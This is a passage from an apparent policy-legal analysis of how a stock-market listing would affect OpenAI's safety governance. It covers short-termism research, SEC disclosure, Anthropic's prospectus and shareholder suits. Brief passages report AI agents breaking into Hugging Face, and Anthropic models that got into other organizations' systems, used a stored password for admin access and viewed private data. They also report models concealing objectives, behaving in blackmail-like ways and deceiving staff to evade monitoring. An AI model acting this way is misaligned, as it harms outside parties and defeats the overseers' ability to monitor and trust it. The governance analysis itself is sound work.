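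All the companies in this study were listed, so it measures the pressure of earnings targets rather than the effect of being listed. Companies that narrowly meet forecasts may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed workplaces at 244 listed companies that private equity firms took private between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with similar workplaces elsewhere. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11.1% to 15.0%. Government inspectors on surprise visits also cited the companies less often for violations, so the companies probably weren't just recording fewer injuries.

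Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and in which short-term investors had held many shares, as one would expect if the stock market had made managers neglect safety. However, the new owners also monitored operations more closely and refocused companies on their main business. They may also have been preparing to sell, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to go public again. Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-termism speculative, but their results show that a change of owner can improve safety within about two years.

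Analysts may also do some good. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts can create pressure to reach a profit target, but they can also ask awkward questions about accidents. At OpenAI, they would need to understand AI safety well enough to ask useful questions about it.

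Recent work suggests that the form of executive pay matters. *CEO risk taking equity incentives and workplace misconduct* (2025), published in *The Accounting Review*, examines how much a chief executive gains when the company's share price becomes more volatile. Stock options produce such gains, much as the Foundation's warrant does. Companies whose chief executives had more to gain from volatility increased workloads and cut back safety measures, according to HR Grapevine (2025). The Foundation should therefore be wary of large option grants to OpenAI's executives.

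*Rank and file employee stock options and workplace safety* (2025) finds the opposite for ordinary employees, linking their stock options to fewer injuries, apparently because they stay longer and cooperate more. This is evidence against the simple view that a financial interest in the share price makes staff careless. But factory workers are the ones hurt in factory accidents, whereas most victims of a dangerous AI model would be outsiders, so OpenAI's employees have less personal reason to insist on safety.

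Pollution is a closer comparison because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes 2022 research that found American companies released 15% more toxic substances when they narrowly met or beat forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. But this research covers only routine harm that happens often enough to measure. A disaster caused by an AI model might happen once or never, so no statistical study of ordinary companies can show how managers would treat that risk.

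### The sceptics' case

The Harvard law professor Mark Roe and the University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan think critics greatly exaggerate the damage from short-termism. Kaplan points out that since about 1980 critics have accused American companies of neglecting the future. That neglect should have reduced profits by now, but profits have been high. Private equity and venture capital funds should also have consistently earned spectacular returns by buying the projects that impatient shareholders rejected, but they have not. Roe adds that American companies' R&D spending has grown faster than the economy.

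Share prices also support the sceptics. Investors valued Amazon highly for years while it made little or no profit. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, although it had made only a small operating profit in the second quarter. The next few quarters' earnings could not justify that price, so its buyers must expect very large profits years from now.

Investors that patient should tolerate a short safety delay. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a halt delays all its future profits by three months without reducing them. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the company's value falls by 1.9%, or $19 billion. At 16%, it falls by 3.6%, or $36 billion. Holding back a single model should cost less than either figure, because the company would still earn money from its other products.

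A much larger fall would not prove that investors are impatient. They might fear that customers will switch to a competitor and never return, or they might have learned that the model has a serious flaw, and patient investors would care about both. Critics therefore claim too much when they blame every price drop after a delay on short-termism.

The sceptics' evidence is mostly about the economy as a whole, so it is compatible with bad decisions at many individual companies. For example, a 12% higher injury rate at companies that narrowly meet their targets would hardly show in national profits. A high valuation can also create pressure, because even a successful quarter can disappoint investors who have paid for very fast growth.

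Roe also argues, more importantly for AI safety, that companies usually pollute because the harm falls on other people, which longer horizons would not change. If he is right, protecting OpenAI's managers from the stock market would not be enough. Somebody would still have to make them take harm to outsiders into account, which is the purpose of the safety clause.

### When shareholders cannot replace the board

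Many accounts of short-termism rely on a threat to managers' jobs. If the share price drops, a hostile bidder may buy the company or shareholders may elect new directors. The Foundation's sole power to appoint directors removes most of that threat at OpenAI.

There is some evidence that protecting chief executives from dismissal helps innovation. In Bernstein's data, patent quality fell less after an IPO, and fewer inventors left, when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. This measure is too crude for OpenAI. It would put the company in the group with larger declines because Altman is chief executive and Taylor chairs the board, but OpenAI's bylaws make the chief executive hard to fire anyway.

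Research on companies with unequal voting rights is closer to OpenAI's situation. Jordan, Kim and Liu found that these companies faced less short-term market pressure and had more opportunities for growth than companies with one class of shares. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that investors valued companies with unequal voting rights more highly than similar companies at the IPO, but that the advantage faded within about six to nine years. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that a company was worth less the further its insiders' votes exceeded their economic stake.

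Founders with exciting businesses can more easily persuade investors to accept weaker voting rights, so the early advantage may come from the business rather than the voting structure. These studies also measure market value and growth, so a foundation that gave up profit for safety would look like a failure in market value even if it did what its mission required.

Managers who are safe from shareholders may also use their freedom to avoid trouble. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied American states that passed laws against hostile takeovers and found that companies there closed fewer old factories, built fewer new ones, and became less productive. The researchers suggest that many managers preferred a quiet life. The same preference could lead members of a safety committee to accept management's assurances rather than start a dispute over a popular product.

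Evidence from China suggests that control alone may not prevent short-termism. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2021 study which found that Chinese state-owned companies under pressure to meet earnings targets released more toxic gas, apparently because they spent less on controlling pollution. This happened even though ordinary shareholders could not take control of the companies from the state. The comparison with a charity is imperfect, because the pressure may have come from officials who judge managers by profit. But the Foundation could create the same problem if it let OpenAI Group reward executives mainly for revenue or the share price.

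Class N stock should therefore protect OpenAI's directors better than it protects managers and staff. The injury studies suggest that earnings pressure increases ordinary harm by about a tenth, far less than if it made companies indifferent to safety. At OpenAI, an effect of that size would probably show up in smaller decisions that never reach the SSC, such as whether to repeat a test with an ambiguous result when the launch is a week away.

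## What a listed AI developer must tell investors about risk

US securities law makes listed companies disclose a great deal, but mostly on subjects the rules specify, and only when the facts are material. A safety finding can matter a lot to the public without being material to investors. If OpenAI's staff decided not to repeat an ambiguous test, for example, the decision would probably never appear in the company's public filings, even after a listing.

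### What the prospectus has to contain

SEC rules require an S-1 to describe the factors that make the shares speculative or risky. The company has to explain how each risk affects it, but doesn't have to estimate how likely the risk is.

In a separate section explaining the accounts, managers must describe any known trend or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, costs or cash. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". The possibility that OpenAI's SSC will halt a release is a risk factor. If the committee had already halted a model that managers were counting on for next year's growth, the managers would have to discuss the halt as a known uncertainty.

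The company must also describe material lawsuits, including cases it knows a government authority is planning. It can generally leave out a claim for damages of up to 10% of its current assets, so a company with $50 billion in cash and other short-term assets could omit a $4 billion claim. The rule is less clear about investigations that have not become cases, though companies usually mention serious ones among the risk factors. OpenAI was under investigation before the Hugging Face inquiry began. In July, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California's Attorney General, responding to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company.

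An S-1 must describe the company's related-party dealings, which are transactions with its insiders, from the last three years. The requirement covers transactions that exceeded $120,000 and in which a director, an executive, a holder of more than 5% of the shares, or a close relative of one of them had a material interest.

### What the company reports after listing

A listed company updates its risk factors every year on Form 10-K and reports material changes to them each quarter on Form 10-Q. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days. These include the departure of a director or chief executive, a change of control, a charter amendment not already disclosed in a proxy statement, and a material change to a major contract outside the ordinary course of business.

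Form 8-K would make it hard for OpenAI to weaken the Foundation's control quietly. The company would have to report within days if it rewrote the SSC's contract in an important way or if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock. But the form's rules on departures cover only the listed company's own directors and officers. If the Foundation removed Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano from the SSC, OpenAI would not have to file anything, because neither is a director of OpenAI Group.

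No item on Form 8-K covers a delayed product or a dangerous test result. Since 2023 companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents, but the SEC defined these as threats to the company's own systems and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the main victim. If both companies had been listed, the rule would have applied more naturally to Hugging Face than to OpenAI.

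Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars selective disclosure. If an executive deliberately gives material news to an analyst or a large shareholder who might trade on it, the company must publish the news at the same time. After an accidental leak, it must publish promptly, normally within 24 hours. Altman could not tell a favored fund about an SSC halt before telling everyone else. He could first tell a regulator, or an outside safety tester who had agreed to keep the news confidential.

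### When a fact is material

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. This is hard to apply to something that may never happen. The Court took up that problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had three times denied being in merger talks and then merged. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

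expected loss = probability of the event × loss to the company if it happens

Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and managers see a 5% chance that the SSC will halt the next flagship release, which would cut the company's value by $100 billion. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Event | Probability | Loss to the company | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
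| SSC halts the flagship release | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| The same halt, after the model fails an important test | 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion | 5% |
| An accident destroys the company | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |
| An accident costs outsiders $200 billion and the company $10 billion | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.05% |

The Court set no cut-off. An expected loss of 0.5% is smaller than many ordinary daily movements in a share price, so the 5% chance of a halt is probably not material by itself, but the 50% chance very likely is. But judges do not rely only on such calculations. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy that some users blamed for loss of smell, the Court held that safety reports can be material even when there are too few for statistical significance. OpenAI's lawyers therefore couldn't dismiss a worrying test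 result just because the sample was small.

Whether a risk is material also depends on the company's size. A $5 billion expected loss is 0.5% of a company worth $1 trillion but 5% of one worth $100 billion. As a developer grows, the same incident becomes less material to its investors, even though it is just as dangerous to everyone else.

### What a company can keep to itself

A company does not always have to disclose even a material fact immediately. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading", the Court wrote in *Basic*. The duty usually comes from a specific SEC rule, a plan by the company or its insiders to trade its securities, or an earlier statement that would mislead people without the new fact. If OpenAI had told investors that a model would launch in March, it would have much less freedom to keep quiet about a halt. The exchanges go further and expect listed companies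 to release material news promptly. But they allow exceptions for confidential matters, and investors generally cannot sue over a breach of exchange rules.

The other limit is that harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it reaches shareholders. In the table's last case, the expected harm to outsiders is $10 billion, 20 times the expected loss to the company, yet the risk would probably not be material. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed several ways such harm could reach shareholders, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and the loss of business customers' trust.

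The test understates the harm of the very worst outcomes. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, so an accident that bankrupts OpenAI and one that kills most of humanity have the same magnitude under the test. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) asks how the law firms working on the two listings, including Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI, would write up a catastrophe of that kind as a risk factor.

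### How Anthropic described the danger

Anthropic disclosed its risks to investors on October 26, 2026, in the first full prospectus from a company whose main business is frontier AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had gone public earlier in the year with 38 pages of risk factors in a prospectus of more than 250. It also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so AI was only one of several businesses whose risks it had to cover. The length of a risk section is also a poor guide to its candor. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk, Meta used 15,600, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that had no comparable threat to humanity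 to explain, used 50,400.

In its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic is more direct about its existing models, stating that the most capable ones have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It describes its safeguards as incomplete and admits that people have got around them.

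According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also warns that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. This last warning is the most useful to an investor, because the company could have to pay for uninsured harm to outsiders.

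Anthropic also disclosed that a configuration error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left four models connected to the internet, and that they got into other organizations' systems for between 10 and 34 hours. One used a stored password to gain administrator access and looked at a person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to escape oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

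The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anthropic did not name the model or say when the delay happened or whether it pushed back the launch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. Because Anthropic gave no date or cost for the delay, investors could learn that it sometimes accepts delays but not how much it would give up for security.

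Anthropic also presents its views on safety as a political risk. It told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expects to continue its advocacy. The same section of the filing covers its court fight over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the possible return of export controls on its models.

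The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel" and states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its directors' balancing duty may conflict with financial performance and lower the value of the shares. Before the filing, Fried and Reiter could note only that some undisclosed supermajority of stockholders could change the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) worked out from the published text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A listing can therefore make public the kind of governance detail that outsiders have been asking OpenAI for.

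### Whether the prospectus plays down the danger

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and understates both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

He is right about the passive voice. "Concerns have been raised" presents extinction as something people worry about, with no estimate of its likelihood, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion faced even a 10% chance of losing everything, their expected loss would be $150 billion, which is hard to call routine. Amodei's figure covers all AI, not only Anthropic's, but shareholders would lose their money whichever company caused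 the disaster.

The charge fits the rest of the text less well. A company trying to sound normal would be unlikely to volunteer that its models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, as Mills reports, or that it may become worse at telling whether they are aligned. Anthropic repeatedly ties these problems to its reputation and revenue, but risk factors are meant to describe threats to the people buying the shares. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) objects that nobody consulted everyone else, which is a fair complaint about securities law but not evidence that Anthropic hid anything.

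A more serious weakness is that the warnings cover opposite risks. Anthropic tells investors that its models may advance faster than it can develop safeguards, and also that safeguards may slow it down. According to Mowshowitz, it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, and that it will not slow the frontier alone. The company will have warned investors whether it turns out too cautious or too reckless, so they can't tell from the list which risk its managers would choose.

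Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August outside the securities rules, gives investors a better idea of how likely a danger is than the 93 pages of risk factors do. In it the company argues, for example, that unknown severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". It also sets out the limitations of its argument, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

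Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares despite the warnings. They may have ignored the warnings, or they may have learned little from them because Amodei had been giving similar ones in public for years.

### What OpenAI would have to reveal

The SSC's contract with OpenAI Group is probably the most valuable document that a listing would make public. SEC rules let companies keep many ordinary business contracts private, but that exception is much narrower for contracts with a major shareholder named in the prospectus, such as the Foundation. OpenAI could redact details that are both immaterial and treated as confidential, but it would struggle to argue that the definition of "safety and security", or a term ending the SSC's rights at the IPO, was immaterial.

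The contract would show the SSC's powers, but not how the SSC has used them. OpenAI would not have to name the models that the SSC asked it to delay, or publish the SSC's minutes, unless the delays were material to investors, and delays to older models probably wouldn't be.

Besides its directors' pay and shareholdings, OpenAI would have to disclose the kinds of business ties its board considered for each director it calls independent. The public would then learn how the board judged the independence of its two bank chief executives. Kolter and Christiano would not normally appear in the tables of directors' pay and shareholdings, so the public might still not know whether any member of the SSC held OpenAI stock.

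A listing would reveal only some of Altman's outside investments. Securities law would require OpenAI to describe its dealings in which he has a material interest, with an exception for small stakes, but it would not require him to publish his personal portfolio. Suppose Altman owned 8% of a power company that sold OpenAI $1 billion of electricity. OpenAI could generally leave the deal out if his only role at the power company was a board seat and other OpenAI insiders together owned less than 2% of it. If he owned 12%, that exception would not apply.

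Whether OpenAI had to disclose an incident would depend on whether it was material to investors. OpenAI would almost certainly mention the Hugging Face break-in, because regulators are investigating it and customers know about it. It would have less reason to describe the earlier warning signs that its staff saw, although these matter more to anyone judging the SSC. A risk factor that described such break-ins as merely possible, when one had already happened, could mislead investors and expose the company to lawsuits.

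### Requests to the SEC

On May 12, 2026, four weeks before OpenAI announced its filing, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize the company's filings. They worried about reported overlaps between Altman's investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI entered the pooled funds that pensions hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

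EyesOnOpenAI, Aguilar and Bracy's coalition, sent its own letter asking the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each risk in its governance and what that risk could cost investors. In their July article, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the SEC should pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had made those disclosures.

Both groups mostly ask for things within the SEC's power. SEC staff can demand clearer answers and hold up an offering until the prospectus is complete, and the agency can issue a stop order if the prospectus is misleading. It cannot refuse an offering because a charity controls the company or because the chief executive has too many investments. The attorneys general have the easier case, since a separate rule already requires companies to disclose related-party dealings. The coalition wants OpenAI to estimate the financial cost of governance risks, which goes beyond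 what the rules on risk factors require.

The SEC is not known to have responded publicly to either letter. The first sign of a response may come in its staff's comment letters on OpenAI's drafts.

### Proposals to require less disclosure

Meanwhile, the SEC is moving toward lighter rules. Under its proposal for half-yearly reporting, the financial effect of a safety decision could take longer to appear in a company's accounts. If the SSC halted a model in January, a large company's first-quarter report would show the effect by about May 10. With half-yearly reports and the same 40-day deadline, the effect might not appear until August 9. Form 8-K would only partly make up for the delay, because it has no item for a halted model.

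Aguilar and Bracy object that the SEC's other proposal, to give newly listed companies of any size lighter rules, would reduce disclosure for the most valuable offerings. Only "emerging growth companies", those with less than about $1.2 billion in yearly revenue, now get lighter rules. They can provide two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executives' pay. Anthropic did not claim that status in its S-1. If the SEC adopts similar rules before OpenAI lists, OpenAI could disclose less than Anthropic did. With less detail on pay, outsiders would find it harder to check whether bonuses give executives a reason to resist delays.

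### What California already requires

California already requires large AI developers to give the state many safety facts that investors might never see. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers listed and unlisted companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

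SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by harm to the public, with a threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share value explicitly does not count as damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The table shows how both sets of rules would apply to a listed OpenAI.

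| Event | Disclosure to investors | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC delays a flagship model past its announced date | Yes, if the cost is material | None for the delay itself |
| A model in normal use deceives staff to evade monitoring, without affecting sales | Probably none | Report within 15 days if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| AI agents break into another company and nobody is hurt | Only if material to OpenAI | Unclear; depends largely on whether they deceived OpenAI |
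| OpenAI weakens the SSC's contract | Form 8-K within four business days | None, unless it changes the published framework |
| OpenAI releases a new frontier model | Only if material | Public report at release |

SB 53's reporting requirements have no materiality threshold, so a company worth $1 trillion can't leave out a dangerous incident because it cost the company little. But incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about five minutes of OpenAI's expected 2027 revenue of $105 billion.

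## What courts have decided about delays, safety and shareholder suits

Suppose OpenAI lists at $100 a share, which values it at $1 trillion, and sells $60 billion of stock. A few months later, the SSC halts a model that managers had told investors to expect in March. The shares fall 15%, cutting the company's value by $150 billion. Shareholders' lawyers would quickly look for grounds to sue, and their chances would depend more on what OpenAI had said before the halt than on the halt itself.

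### A claim that the directors gave up too much profit

The most direct suit would accuse OpenAI Group's directors of breaching their duty by accepting the halt. It would probably fail even against an ordinary company. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith for the company's benefit, and the shareholder must rebut that presumption. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued the Chicago Cubs baseball club because its president refused to install lights for night games, partly out of concern for the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

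Directors of ordinary companies face more legal risk if they admit they are not trying to benefit stockholders. Craigslist's controlling directors adopted a takeover defense to protect the website's community-minded culture from future owners. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), reasoning that people who choose a for-profit company must run it for its stockholders' benefit.

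OpenAI Group is a PBC, so its directors can openly weigh the interests of people other than shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors who balance the competing interests badly but have no conflict of interest are not considered disloyal or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for lesser faults, and most do, so OpenAI's directors would be unlikely to owe any.

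Once OpenAI is listed, investors would together need only $2 million of stock, or about 23,530 shares at $85 each, to sue to enforce the balancing duty. In the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), this minimum applied only to derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. It now applies to any suit to enforce the balancing duty. A shareholder with less than $2 million of stock could still sue over fraud or ignored warnings, because the minimum doesn't cover those claims. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum for derivative suits, according to Open Casebook.

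The shareholders' best argument would be that the directors were not disinterested. Nine of them also sit on the Foundation's board, and Delaware courts have long treated people who serve two organizations as conflicted when the organizations' interests differ. Under the PBC statute, owning OpenAI stock does not by itself create a conflict, but that protection does not extend to a seat on a second board. The directors could reply that the Foundation had lost about $31 billion on its own shares, and that the company was obeying a contract that lets the SSC refuse a release. A judge would probably accept that defense, though the overlap between the boards strengthens the shareholders' case.

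### Whether a charter can tell directors to ignore stockholders

No court has ruled on a provision like OpenAI's safety clause. The objection to it is that giving stockholders' financial interests no weight is hard to reconcile with the balancing duty in the PBC statute. A Delaware charter can't override a mandatory part of the state's corporate law.

OpenAI has two good replies. The first is that the duty could apply to how directors run the company overall, and they still consider stockholders' money in every decision outside safety and security. The second is that Delaware gives companies wide freedom to define directors' powers in the charter, and stockholders who buy in an IPO can read the clause beforehand. The Court of Chancery's July 2026 ruling on PBC directors gives some indirect support, because it freed them from the usual duty to seek the highest price when selling control of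 a company. But that ruling lets directors weigh price against other things, while OpenAI's clause has them ignore stockholders' money in safety and security decisions.

The clause is probably valid, but a court may never have to rule on it, because the halt in March would be lawful even without it. An informed and disinterested board could halt a dangerous model under the ordinary balancing standard.

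The clause would matter more if the board had released the model despite serious warnings. Directors could defend a risky release without the clause by pointing to the revenue, but the clause would require them to explain how the release served the mission, and the Foundation or an attorney general could enforce that requirement.

### A claim that OpenAI misled investors about the launch

Shareholders would have a better chance with a securities fraud suit under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They would have to show that OpenAI knowingly or with extreme recklessness made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts usually presume reliance when a stock trades in an efficient market, so thousands of buyers can sue together in a class action.

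A missed launch date is not enough to win a shareholder suit. In spring 2009, Boeing's new 787 airliner failed a test of its wings. Executives kept saying that the plane would first fly by the end of June, then postponed the flight a week before the deadline, and the shares fell by about a tenth in two days. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit in *City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013). The investors had no good evidence that the executives already knew the flight would be late, and the engineers might still have fixed the wings in time. The court held that companies don't have to disclose every setback as it happens.

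The drugmaker Sanofi won a similar case in 2016. It had told investors it was optimistic about when regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis drug, but not that the regulators had repeatedly criticized the drug's trials. The appeals court in New York held that Sanofi could express a sincere opinion without disclosing every fact that weakened that opinion.

In 2016, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let a shareholder suit against Arena Pharmaceuticals go forward. Arena had told investors that animal studies supported the safety of its weight-loss drug, but not that regulators were asking about a study in which rats had developed cancer. The company could have said nothing about the animal studies, but once it cited them as evidence of safety, it could not leave out the troubling one.

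The difference between these cases would probably decide a suit over the March launch. If managers gave the date in January and the model failed its first important test in February, investors would have a weak case. If an executive said testing was going well after the model had failed, they would have a strong one. Shareholders must also plead facts that make a dishonest explanation at least as plausible as an innocent one before they can demand the company's internal documents.

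Merck's withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx is the closest precedent for a halt. In September 2004, Merck took the drug off the market after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell 27% in a day. Investors claimed that the company had played down the danger for years, not that it should have kept selling the drug. Merck agreed in 2016 to pay $830 million to settle.

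A risk warning can itself mislead investors, as one software case shows. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, and did not tell the public for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a fraud suit over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. OpenAI would risk a similar suit if it described AI break-ins as merely possible after the break-in at Hugging Face.

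The SEC can also bring an action. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the model was as safe as any plane that had ever flown, although an internal review had found a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, and its former chief executive paid $1 million.

### Errors in the prospectus

People who bought shares in the offering could hold OpenAI liable without proving that anyone lied. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its registration statement contained a material error when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

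Under Section 11, buyers can recover the difference between the price they paid (capped at the offering price) and what the shares are worth when they sue. In the example, OpenAI sold 600 million shares, so if the halt takes the price from $100 to $85, the maximum claim is $15 a share, or $9 billion. If the shares had first risen to $130 and then fallen 15% to $110.50, buyers could recover nothing under Section 11, because the shares would still be worth more than the offering price. Someone who bought at $130 because of a fraudulent statement could claim up to $19.50 a share under Rule 10b-5.

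OpenAI could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the error caused the fall in its share price. If the prospectus wrongly stated that the SSC had never delayed a model, the company could argue that investors sold in March because they had lost a year's growth, not because they had learned about an old delay. The plaintiffs would answer that buyers who knew the committee's record would have paid less from the start.

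Forecasts in the prospectus have less protection than later ones. Under a safe harbor Congress created in 1995, a company that already files public reports is generally protected if it gave meaningful warnings about what could make a forecast wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. A company going public has no history of public forecasts that buyers can compare with results, and it has a strong reason to be optimistic. OpenAI could not use the safe harbor if it gave the March date on its road show, but it probably could if it first gave the date on an earnings call after listing.

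Even without the safe harbor, a company is not automatically liable when a forecast proves wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become a false statement of fact because it turns out wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to see, such as a failed test. Courts also give some weight to specific warnings alongside a forecast.

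Section 11 suits get harder after the lock-up ends. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they claim was misleading. Shares from the offering are easy to trace at first, but once employees and early investors start selling their own, a buyer on the exchange usually can't tell whether the shares they bought came from the offering.

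The Foundation could be liable along with OpenAI Group. Federal law makes whoever controls a company liable for both kinds of claim, unless the controller had no reason to know the facts or, in fraud cases, acted in good faith. A committee that examines models closely would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know the facts if managers then described those models falsely. The Foundation therefore has a financial reason to read what the company tells investors about safety.

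### When directors ignore a warning

Shareholders can also sue directors for poor oversight. In its 1996 *Caremark* decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They breach this duty if they set up no system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Because a breach counts as disloyalty, a charter can't excuse directors from paying damages.

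These suits almost always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulations, but Delaware's supreme court let the suit proceed because food safety was critical to the company's mission and the board itself had no way of monitoring it. The case settled for $60 million.

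Two years later, in 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning when it refused to dismiss a shareholder suit over the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the suit.

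OpenAI has a safety committee, which puts its directors in a better position than Blue Bell's or Boeing's. But the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, while the duty in *Marchand* falls on the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. Those directors could point out that most of the committee's members probably sit on both boards and that its chair attends the Group board's meetings. They would be safer if OpenAI Group's own minutes showed regular reports on model safety. A suspicious shareholder could ask to inspect those minutes but would have no similar right to the Foundation's, because the Foundation is not the company they own.

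In a case about the software maker SolarWinds, an imperfect oversight system was enough to protect the board. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's product and used it to reach its customers. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, although two committees were responsible for it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. The judge thought the oversight was poor but saw no bad faith, and noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

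By that standard, a suit over something like the Hugging Face break-in would be difficult. If employees saw warning signs and never told the board, directors could say that they had a reporting system and it failed. The suit would be much stronger if the warnings reached the directors and they let the tests continue in order to protect a launch date, and stronger still if OpenAI had also broken a safety law such as California's SB 53. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's found that officers can be liable too, so shareholders might find it easier to pursue an executive who received a warning than directors who didn't.

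Money won in an oversight suit goes to the company, so people hurt by a dangerous model would get nothing from it. Shareholders would also have little reason to sue over a reckless release that made money.

### Harm to investors' other holdings

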